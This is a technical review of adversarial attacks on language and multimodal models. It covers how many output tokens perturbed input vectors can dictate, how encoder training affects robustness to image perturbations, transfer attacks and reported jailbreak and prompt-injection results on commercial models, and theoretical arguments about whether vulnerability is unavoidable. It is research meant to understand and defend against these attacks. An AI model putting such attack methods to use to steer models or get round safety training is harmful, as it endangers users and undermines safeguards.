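k = dp / (χ log₂ V)

A vector with d = 512 dimensions and p = 16 bits per dimension holds 8,192 bits. With a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens, specifying each output token takes 15.6 bits. If the attacker needs χ = 20 input bits to control each output bit, they can dictate 8,192 / (20 × 15.6), or about 26 tokens.

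Fort tested the formula by changing the vectors at the start of a random text until the model continued with a random target sequence. He defined k using the target length at which half of the attacks succeeded. The number of tokens he could control grew in proportion to the number of vectors he changed. It fell as predicted when he changed only some of the numbers in each vector, or when one change had to produce different targets after several texts. In Pythia-70M, he could still control about 8 tokens after 2,000 tokens of unrelated text by changing the first vector.

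Fort reports that χ stayed between about 16 and 25 in models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. His detailed results support this range only for the five Pythia models, where χ was between 15 and 25. Three models from other families had values from 27 to 49.

Later work on larger models found even greater differences. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) adjusted one input vector until a model reproduced a chosen text with at least 99% of tokens correct. The table uses their results for random words, which a model cannot predict from its knowledge of language, with χ calculated from the formula.

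| Test | Model | Width d | Tokens per vector | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Fort | Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Fort | Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Fort | Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |
| Kuratov and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 139 | 15 |
| Kuratov and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 316 | 6 |
| Kuratov and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 792 | 5 |

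The two tests use different definitions of success but give nearly the same result for Pythia-1.4B. The number of tokens varies sevenfold among the three models with a width of 2,048, so width alone does not determine control. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that better training lets a model use more of a vector's capacity.

Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, tested models that had to produce the whole text at once from two trained vectors. Three Pythia models each produced about 90 tokens of random text, although the widest model's vectors had 2.7 times as many dimensions as the narrowest's. The optimisation often stopped before converging, so these figures may be too low. Among Llama models, the number did rise with size, from 256 to 512 tokens.

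The formula is therefore useful for comparing attacks on one model, but χ has to be measured for each model. The measurements also stop at 8 billion parameters, far below the size of frontier models.

### Why more bits do not mean more vulnerability

The raw bit counts of common inputs differ enormously:

| Input | Bits |
|---|---|
| 100 text tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | about 1,560 |
| One second of sound, with 16,000 samples of 16 bits | 256,000 |
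| A 224 by 224 colour image, with 8 bits per value | 1.2 million |
| Changes of up to 8/255 to each value of that image | about 615,000 |

Even an attacker limited to changes of up to 8/255 can choose among 17 levels for each value, and so controls about half of the image's bits.

These numbers measure an attacker's freedom rather than a model's vulnerability. Fort placed no limit on the size of the changes, so his results do not show how small a successful change could be. Users also want some control over a language model's output. When a capable model correctly repeats a 100-token passage at a user's request, about 100 input tokens dictate 100 output tokens.

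Many harmful attacks need very little control over a model's output. Changing an answer from "safe" to "unsafe" takes one bit, and 100 text tokens contain far more than that. On Pythia-70M, attacking continuous vectors gave the attacker many more bits than attacking tokens, but less control per bit, with a χ of 21.7 compared with 8.3 for tokens.

Fort set the language model's vectors freely, but someone who supplies an image cannot. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, the 576 image vectors have 4,096 numbers each, or about 38 million bits at 16 bits per number. The image has only 2.7 million bits, so most combinations of vectors do not correspond to any image. Which combinations an attacker can reach, and how far a small change to the image moves the vectors, depend on the encoder.

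### Replacing the image encoder

Comparing encoders is a good way to separate the effects of dimension from those of training. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built versions of LLaVA with differently trained encoders and attacked them with full access to the model. They measured accuracy on questions about images and the quality of image captions, which they scored with CIDEr. CIDEr measures similarity to captions written by people and can exceed 100. The table shows averages over two captioning datasets and four question datasets under their strongest attack, with a budget of 8/255.

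| Encoder and its training | Captions, no attack | Captions, attacked | Questions, no attack | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary training | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarial training on ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| FARE, which is CLIP with adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXL-G, adversarial training on web images with captions, then on ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
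| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial training on web images with captions | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

FARE has the same architecture as CLIP and takes images of the same size, so its advantage under attack cannot come from a lower input dimension. AdvXLCLIP-L also has CLIP's architecture, and its advantage is much larger. On the COCO captioning dataset, it scored 53.1 under attack, compared with 1.6 for CLIP, and its score without an attack was only one point lower than CLIP's. The two models were trained on different image datasets, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

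The kind of adversarial training matters as well. FARE's training keeps its output close to CLIP's so that people can insert it into existing models without retraining them. Malik and colleagues argue that this restriction limits its robustness. ViT-B/16 was trained only to assign ImageNet labels and gave poor captions even without an attack. AdvXLCLIP-L was trained to match attacked images with their captions, which is closer to what a multimodal model needs. It was more robust than the larger AdvXL-G, whose training ended with ImageNet labels.

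Weak attacks again made models look safer than they were. On COCO, FARE scored 48.6 under a single attack with a budget of 8/255, but only 17.9 when the attack made repeated attempts using several correct captions.

Adversarial training of the rest of the model could not make up for an ordinary encoder. When Malik and colleagues tried this with CLIP, the average caption score without an attack fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and performance under the strongest attack was zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and accuracy on questions from 25.9% to 30.2%. The encoder was held fixed for these results, and allowing it to change lowered the caption score under attack to 35.1.

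Robust encoders also helped against attacks with other aims. In a small test with 25 images and three target captions for each, attacks forced the version with CLIP to produce the target caption almost every time. FARE partly protected the model at 4/255 but mostly failed at 8/255, while the models with AdvXLCLIP-L resisted most attacks. The AdvXLCLIP-L models also produced much less toxic text when attackers combined altered images with harmful requests, although their training included no such attacks.

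Malik and colleagues also tried adding random noise to each image before it reached the encoder, a defence that requires no training. With noise, the ordinary model performed as well under attack as the robust ones, even when the attack accounted for random noise. The noise moved the encoder's output for an attacked image closer to its output for the original, raising their cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. For the robust model, the similarity was about 0.95 with or without noise. The defence fails against attackers with full access who adapt to it, so it cannot replace a robust encoder.

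### Where robustness arises and what it costs

Much of an encoder's robustness seems to depend on its first few layers. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gradually replaced parts of an ordinary CLIP encoder with the corresponding parts of FARE. On Caltech256, a collection of images of everyday objects, the ordinary encoder's robust accuracy was zero under attacks with a budget of 4/255. Replacing just the first layer raised it to 55.0%. Also replacing the next component, which combines information from different patches, raised it to 80.7%. Replacing later layers added little.

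The first layer of FARE reduces fine detail and strengthens broad shapes. The output of the next component depends less on the image than it does in ordinary CLIP. Nie and colleagues compared this component's output for a plain white image with its output for 500 other images and found an average similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP. Changes to the deeper layers mainly reduced accuracy on new kinds of images.

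The loss of fine detail may explain why robust encoders can make a model worse at reading text in images. When Malik and colleagues replaced CLIP with FARE, the COCO caption score without an attack fell by about 10%. On TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in photographs, accuracy fell from 42.9% to 31.0%, a relative loss of 28%. With AdvXLCLIP-L, it fell only to 39.0%.

Nie and colleagues then tried to make CLIP robust without retraining it. Their method, R-Adapt, blurs the image slightly and replaces the output of the second component with fixed values. A trained version, R-Adapt+, learns these values from 2,000 attacked images and mixes them with the original output. The table shows average accuracy on 16 classification datasets. The last column gives accuracy under APGD-CE, one of the attacks in AutoAttack.

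| | No attack | PGD, 4/255 | APGD-CE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.8% | 0% | 0% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt, no training | 66.2% | 39.2% | 48.4% |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0% | 53.5% | 57.2% |

R-Adapt+ recovers most of the accuracy that FARE loses on unattacked inputs. Its advantage in robustness is less certain, because some of the attacks seem not to have worked properly. APGD-CE is normally at least as strong as PGD, but here it caused fewer errors in both versions of R-Adapt. Against another standard attack, R-Adapt+ had 59.4% accuracy at both 2/255 and 4/255, although doubling the budget should help the attacker. Judged by the lowest figure in each row, FARE and R-Adapt+ are about equally robust.

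The replacement experiment is still informative because changing a small part of the network had a large effect without changing the number of pixels. An ordinary CLIP encoder passes on patterns that a robust one filters out early. This fits the earlier finding that an attacker can alter noise so that CLIP matches it to almost any text.

### When attacks transfer between models

Outsiders usually have no access to a commercial model's parameters, so they depend on transfer attacks or repeated queries. Two studies from 2024 reported that altered images designed to make one multimodal model comply with harmful requests did not work on others. This was surprising because attacks on image classifiers and text attacks on language models often transfer.

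Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, attribute the difference to where an attack acts. Two networks can give the same output for every input but use different internal coordinates. An altered input then has the same effect on both, but the same change to their internal vectors generally affects them differently, because the same numbers have different meanings in each network.

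They work this out for the case where one network's coordinates are a random rotation of the other's. If the internal vectors have H dimensions, an internal attack on the first network has an average effect on the second of about

√(2 / πH)

of its original size, and it is equally likely to help or harm the attacker. For H = 4,096, the average is 1.2%. The probability of keeping even a tenth of the original effect is less than 3 in a billion. In this case, a higher dimension protects the second network, because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular.

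Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Among ten copies of ResNet-18 trained from different random weights, altered images usually transferred, but changes to internal vectors rarely did. Vectors trained to make one language model comply with harmful requests mostly failed on other models of the same width, but they transferred among 13 versions of one Llama model with different amounts and kinds of further training. The internal vectors of these versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

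In a language model with a separate image encoder, an image resembles a change to the model's internal vectors. Gupta and colleagues found that the projectors of 16 such models produced dissimilar vectors for the same images. Text attacks on two of the models succeeded on the others at rates from 0 to 100%. Attacks also transferred between language models when the researchers bypassed the encoder and projector and optimised the image vectors directly. This suggests that differences between projectors prevented altered images from transferring.

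Real networks differ by more than the rotation this explanation assumes, and the experiments did not cover models that process images and text together from the start. An image is also an ordinary input to the encoder, so attacks that exploit patterns shared by many encoders should transfer. If larger models develop more similar internal vectors, as some researchers argue, the protection against transfer could weaken as models grow.

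### Commercial models

Transfer attacks work on current commercial systems. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured an average success rate of 77.1% across ten frontier models, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

These attacks were meant to change how a model describes an image, while the failed attacks in the earlier studies were meant to make it comply with harmful requests. Models that describe images accurately have to respond to many of the same visual patterns, so attacks that cause mistaken descriptions may transfer between models more easily than attacks that cause compliance.

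The laboratories' own results mostly concern different risks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, which reports the model's safety tests, includes one for unsafe output in response to image inputs. That test measures how the model handles harmful requests, not how accurately it interprets an image after a worst-case change to the pixels. The independent *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) also covers requests that combine images and text, using safety benchmarks and established jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safety training).

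OpenAI reports that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with an additional protection turned on. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

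These are real improvements, but the tests don't measure robust accuracy for images or sound. A model could learn to ignore hidden instructions and still mistake an altered photograph for a different scene. OpenAI also warns in the GPT-5.2 card that its prompt-injection tests overstate robustness because they include only known attacks.

### Audio and video

There is much less evidence for audio and video than for images. Jain and colleagues compiled 65 studies of multimodal language models' weaknesses and attacks on them. Of these, 58 involved images or video, 9 involved audio, and only 4 specifically targeted video. The survey excludes papers that had not passed peer review, so it misses some recent work.

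Audio encoders probably have similar weaknesses to image encoders. Researchers have fooled speech and audio classifiers with small changes to the sound wave. Jain and colleagues argue that multimodal models inherit such weaknesses when they reuse existing encoders. Ten seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second contain 160,000 values, about as many as a 224 by 224 colour image. But many encoders first convert sound into a coarser record of its frequencies, which may remove some of the attacker's changes.

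Each frame of video adds input values, though many models use only a sample of the frames. An attacker might spread a change across frames or concentrate it in the ones the model uses. To learn how much this matters, researchers would need to compare ordinary and robust encoders on the same video and audio tasks, as Malik and colleagues did for images.

### Dimension or encoder training?

For images, the evidence suggests that ordinary models fail almost completely under attack mainly because of how their encoders were trained. CLIP and FARE accept the same number of pixels, yet only CLIP's question-answering accuracy falls to zero. AdvXLCLIP-L has the same architecture as CLIP and performs almost the same on normal images, but it is much more robust than FARE. A theory based only on the number of input bits cannot explain these differences.

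The high dimension of images may still make robust training necessary, because an ordinary encoder's small sensitivities to many input values can add up to a large change in its output, as the linearity explanation predicts.

The robust encoders are still vulnerable. AdvXLCLIP-L loses more than half of its caption score under the strongest attack at 8/255. Part of this loss may come from training against changes smaller than 8/255. AdvXL-G, trained against changes of up to 4/255, kept 88% of its COCO score under a single attack of that size, but only 42% under the strongest attack at 8/255. None of these experiments varied the image resolution while keeping the encoder's training the same, so they cannot show how much of the remaining vulnerability comes from dimension.

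Adding a modality also lets an attacker choose which input to target. A model that resists every text attack can still be vulnerable through images if its image encoder is weaker. Training the language model more thoroughly may not fix this, since adversarial training of LLaVA failed when its encoder was ordinary CLIP. A new encoder therefore needs its own robust training and its own adversarial tests.

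## In what sense vulnerability could be unavoidable

Calling adversarial vulnerability "unavoidable" can mean several things, and not all of them put robustness out of reach. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why every known classifier is vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
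3. The available data would be enough, but no efficient algorithm can find the classifier.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet. This covers the case in which ordinary training settles on a fragile network although a robust one exists.

The theorems based on concentration of measure support the first claim, but their premises fail or are too weak for the photographs measured by Malekzadeh Goradel et al. and Mahloujifar et al. A robust classifier could exist even if the other three claims are true.

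### Errors are not the same as vulnerability

Every classifier that assigns more than one label has a decision boundary, and a tiny perturbation can change the label of an input at that boundary. Nearly every classifier also makes some errors. Neither fact implies that an attacker can change the label of most inputs within a fixed limit on perturbation size.

In the Gaussian example with a 1% error rate, a perturbation budget of 2.33 makes half of all inputs vulnerable, but a budget of 0.1 raises the vulnerable share only from 1% to 1.3%.

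Even a small share of vulnerable inputs can matter. If 7% of inputs are vulnerable, as Prescott and colleagues estimate for CIFAR-10, an attacker who can try 50 inputs has a 97% chance of finding at least one that works. A proof that some errors always remain is therefore bad news for a system that must never fail, but it doesn't explain why ordinary image classifiers fail on almost every attacked input.

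### When robustness takes more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, by Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, supports the second claim with two bell-shaped classes. Each input is

x = yθ + σg

where y is the label (+1 or −1), θ is an unknown list of d numbers and g is independent bell-curve noise. For a worked example, let every entry of θ be +1 or −1, and let σ = d^(1/4)/2. The noise in each value is then 3.7 times as large as the signal for d = 3,072 and 9.8 times as large for d = 150,528.

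One training example is enough for ordinary accuracy if a linear classifier uses w = yx as its weights. On a new input, the score in favour of the correct label averages d, with a standard deviation of about σ²√d = d/4. The average is nearly four standard deviations above zero, so the classifier is almost always right.

An attacker who can change each value by ε can lower that score by ε‖w‖₁. The weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 0.8σ, so the attack removes about 0.8σεd. This cancels the whole score when ε reaches about 1/(0.8σ), a threshold that shrinks as d grows. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the number of examples needed to withstand a given ε is proportional to ε²σ², or ε²√d.

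| | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed for over 99% ordinary accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Change per value that defeats the one-example classifier on a typical input | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Examples needed to withstand a change of 0.5 on a typical input | about 3 | about 19 |

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method can do much better. In their proof, the entries of θ also follow a bell curve:

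1. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is a list z, whose entries have a standard deviation of √(n/(σ² + n)).
2. As far as the learner can tell, new inputs of class +1 are spread around z, and those of class −1 are spread in the same way around −z.
3. If no entry of z is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract z from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of class −1. The two classes then look identical, and any classifier is wrong half the time.
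4. The largest of d entries is typically about √(2 ln d) standard deviations, so the attack works when n is below about ε²σ²/(2 ln d).

The number of examples needed thus grows as √d, up to a logarithmic factor. The attack uses one perturbation per class and works against every learning method, so it also transfers between models. But with the noise level above and d = 150,528, the proof shows only that a learner needs more than about four examples to withstand changes as large as the signal.

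The gap also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every input value is either +1 or −1 and is only slightly more likely than not to match the class label. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. A classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 needs only one example, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and a fixed rounding layer greatly reduced the number of them that robust training required. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

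On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, robust accuracy kept improving with more training data well after ordinary accuracy had stopped. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training fitted the training images even under attack, but reached only 47% robust accuracy on new images. Both results fit the second claim, but they do not show how much data would be enough.

Bubeck and colleagues proved an upper limit on the number of examples that robust learning needs. Suppose the true distribution is one of N possibilities and each has a robust classifier. A learner can then test all N classifiers on attacked training examples and keep the best, which takes a number of examples proportional to log N. The problem Schmidt and colleagues studied has about 2^d possibilities, so on the order of d examples are enough. If a neural network generates the data, the learner needs roughly as many examples as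 the network's number of weights times its number of layers. Exponential requirements, like the one Wu and colleagues proved, can arise only when N is vastly larger.

Nobody knows which family of distributions photographs belong to, so this doesn't give a number for real images. The learner would also have to test every candidate, which could take exponential time even when the data are sufficient.

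### When no efficient algorithm can find the classifier

To show that the third claim can be true, Bubeck and colleagues built a task in which the robust evidence is present but hidden. Along one secret direction, inputs of class A lie close to −1 or +1 equally often. Inputs of class B lie close to 0 two thirds of the time, and otherwise close to −1.73 or +1.73. Anyone who knows the direction can easily tell the classes apart. But both classes have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and no skew, like a bell curve, so an algorithm that uses only these statistics can't distinguish them.

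The average fourth power would distinguish the classes, since it is about 1 for A and 3 for B. The actual construction therefore uses more values, which match the bell curve on many more averages. This brings the classes closer along each secret direction, so Bubeck and colleagues use many such directions to keep them well apart overall. In all other directions, both classes follow a bell curve exactly.

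They then add one more input value, which is 0 for class A and a small number ρ for class B. A linear classifier can classify every input correctly using this value alone, but an attacker can switch it to the other class's value by changing it by ρ, so a robust classifier has to find the secret directions.

The proof covers statistical query algorithms, which learn from averages over the data instead of individual examples. Most common methods work this way, including the gradient descent used to train neural networks. Each query can detect only a tiny fraction of the possible secret directions, so these algorithms need exponentially many queries. A brute-force search needs only about d examples, but it takes exponential time.

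The robust classifier in this task tolerates changes that grow more slowly than √(log d), while a typical input has a length of about √d. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, made the tolerated change comparable to the input itself. Their task uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can tell from pure chance:

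- Class 0 consists of a 0 followed by an output of the generator.
- Class 1 consists of a 1 followed by a truly random string.

The first bit of each input reveals the correct label until an attacker sets it to 0. The classifier must then recognise the generator's outputs, which is feasible only with a secret key.

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, pointed out that even with the key, the known efficient classifier tolerates only a fixed number of changed bits. They solved this problem with an error-correcting code, which can recover a message after many of its bits have changed. In outline, each input contains the unencoded label followed by an encoded message. The message contains a random string r and one more bit, the label scrambled by a secret function of r. With the secret key, a classifier can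 decode the message and unscramble the label even if an attacker flips an eighth of all the bits. Without the key, training examples don't help, because each new input has a new r.

This version requires only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Degwekar and colleagues also built tasks for which a robust classifier exists but every such classifier is too slow to run. Constructing these tasks requires no cryptographic assumption, only a function that is hard to compute on typical inputs.

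None of these tasks resembles recognising a cat, and Bubeck and colleagues call a similar proof for natural data the most important open question for their thesis. Degwekar and colleagues give a reason to doubt that such a proof exists. They proved that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, the task can be used to build a one-way function and, under some further conditions, a weak form of public-key encryption. They would be very surprised if ordinary image classification could be used for cryptography, and they suggest that efficient robust training methods for natural tasks may exist but be undiscovered. However, their argument covers only tasks where a single efficient attack defeats every classifier that an efficient algorithm could learn, so photographs could still be hard to learn robustly in a weaker sense.

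Computational limits can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* constructs a task in which adversarial examples exist near many inputs, but an attacker with limited computing power rarely finds them.

### Whether the complexity results of 2026 matter

AI systems settled several famous questions about the difficulty of computation in 2026, so the assumptions behind these proofs need a fresh look.

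| Result | What it assumes | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden directions (Bubeck and colleagues) | Nothing unproved, but it covers only statistical query algorithms | Unaffected |
| Robust classifiers too slow to run (Degwekar and colleagues) | A function that is hard on typical inputs | Unaffected |
| Error-correcting version (Degwekar and colleagues) | One-way functions exist | Unproved, not refuted |
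| A version with easier ordinary learning (Degwekar and colleagues) | Learning parity with noise or learning with errors is hard | New attacks on learning with errors |

One-way functions cannot exist if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that whether P = NP is still an open question, and that an efficient method for solving all such problems would break cryptography. It would also rule out the third claim in the form that Degwekar and colleagues use, since any task that fits that form implies a one-way function.

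The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis has much less effect. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm for k-SAT, a standard logic problem with n variables, as about

2^(c · n · log log n / √(log n))

for some constant c. With logarithms to base 2, the factor that multiplies cn is still 0.97 for a million variables. The algorithm is far from polynomial time, which is the standard of efficiency in these proofs. Reversing a one-way function is also a logic problem, but usually one with many more variables than the function has input bits, so the new algorithm may be no faster than trying every input.

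The case that learning with errors is hard has weakened more. This problem is to recover a secret from linear equations whose answers contain small random errors. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) solves the basic version in time 2^(cn/ln ln n) for certain ranges of parameters. The divisor in that exponent, ln ln n, is only 1.9 for n = 1,000. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting, applies the new k-SAT method to structured versions of the problem. Its result depends on unconfirmed conditions and is not a practical attack.

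Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* reports that Anthropic has announced a new way to solve a related lattice problem, which in theory offers a new way to break two encryption schemes. If such an attack ran in polynomial time on the parameters that Degwekar and colleagues need, the learning-with-errors version of their theorem would fail. The version based on one-way functions would still hold unless the attack also worked against every candidate one-way function.

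### When ordinary training picks a fragile network

Theorems also support the fourth claim. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied two-layer ReLU networks whose training inputs are nearly orthogonal. They proved that gradient descent with extremely small steps ends at a network that small l2 changes can fool, even though a robust network could fit the same data. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended this to clustered data, where the trained network classifies new inputs accurately but is still fragile.

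A simplified example shows why. Let k clusters have centres of length √d at right angles to one another, half of them in each class. Two networks give every centre a score of exactly +1 or −1, as appropriate:

- The pooled network has two neurons. One responds to the sum of all positive centres and the other to the sum of all negative ones.
- The separate network has one neuron per cluster, which stays at zero until the input is more than halfway towards that cluster's centre.

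| d = 3,072 and k = 100 | Pooled network | Separate network |
|---|---|---|
| l2 change that brings a centre's score to zero | √(d/k) = 5.5 | √d/2 = 27.7 |
| Total size of the weights | 0.26 | 3.6 |

The total is the sum, over all neurons, of the length of each neuron's input weights times its output weight, leaving out the thresholds. Once a network classifies all its training data correctly, further gradient descent tends to increase the gap between the classes relative to the size of the weights. Training therefore favours the pooled network, which achieves the same scores with much smaller weights. An attacker can then use a single small change to lower the evidence for all the positive clusters and raise it for all the negative ones. More clusters make the network more vulnerable because many small effects add up, as in the linearity explanation.

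These theorems do not apply directly to image models, because photographs are far from perpendicular to one another (most share features such as overall brightness) and modern networks have many layers. The theorems also describe training without attacks. Adversarial training has a different objective, so a bias towards fragile networks in ordinary training doesn't carry over to it. Malik and colleagues' encoder comparison is better evidence about real models, since CLIP and AdvXLCLIP-L share an architecture but differ greatly in robustness.

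### Human vision as a counterexample

People recognise objects in photographs despite changes that cause ordinary networks to misclassify them. If human vision is robust, then a robust classifier for natural images exists, and it runs fast enough to be useful. For images, that would refute the first claim and rule out the possibility that every robust classifier is too slow. For this reason, Bubeck and colleagues doubt that real images meet the premises of Fawzi and colleagues' theorem.

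The argument is weaker against the second and third claims. A person learns from years of continuous sight, with a visual system that evolved over a far longer period. Human vision therefore doesn't show that a robust classifier can be learned from labelled photographs, or with a laboratory's computing power.

It is also uncertain how robust people are. In *Adversarial examples that fool both human and computer vision*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed attacks on several image networks, adding a step that imitated the early stages of human vision. They showed people each picture for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than when the same perturbation was flipped upside down before being added, so its pattern misled them, not just the noise. The changes were larger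 than the usual budget of 8/255, and people with more time could still recognise the objects.

These were transfer attacks. Nobody can compute the gradient of a brain, so nobody has tested people with the direct, gradient-based attacks that break networks most easily. Robust networks also look much safer under transfer attacks than under direct ones, so people could be considerably less robust to the best possible attack than they appear.

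Because people supply the correct labels, careful human judgement can't be wrong under the error-region definition, though a hurried glance can. Yet Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacks within the usual CIFAR-10 budget change what people see. Human vision is good evidence that robustness to tiny changes is possible, but it doesn't show that robustness is possible at every budget researchers use.

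### What a frontier multimodal system would have to satisfy

| Claim | Premise | Status for a frontier multimodal system |
|---|---|---|
| No robust classifier exists | Each class of inputs has a bounded density | Fails for the photographs measured; untested for sound and video |
| | Inputs are concentrated enough to force high vulnerability | Fails for CIFAR-10 at the usual budget; untested at high resolution and for mixed inputs |
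| | The system chooses from a fixed list of labels | Holds for answers such as "safe" or "unsafe"; fails for free text |
| Too much data | The classes resemble very noisy bell curves | Untested |
| | The training set is smaller than robustness requires | Untested, though more images still improve robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| No efficient algorithm | Training learns from averages over many examples | Holds approximately for gradient descent |
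| | The robust evidence is hidden as well as a cryptographic key | Untested, and implausible for images that people recognise easily |
| Ordinary training picks a fragile network | Two layers, and inputs or clusters nearly at right angles | Fails |
| | A robust network of the same design exists | Partly holds: some image encoders are much more robust than others with the same architecture |

None of the theorems in the table is about a model that reads images and text together and writes free text. Extending them would require a definition of a wrong answer, since many different replies to the same picture can be correct. It would also require a measure of small changes that covers pixels, sound and words.

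An attacker can choose which kind of input to target, so a proof that vulnerability is unavoidable for one kind could establish that the whole system is vulnerable. For example, if every model that interprets speech had some unavoidable weakness, a multimodal model that accepts speech would have it too. A proof that robust image classifiers exist, however, would not show that a multimodal model can resist attacks through its other inputs.
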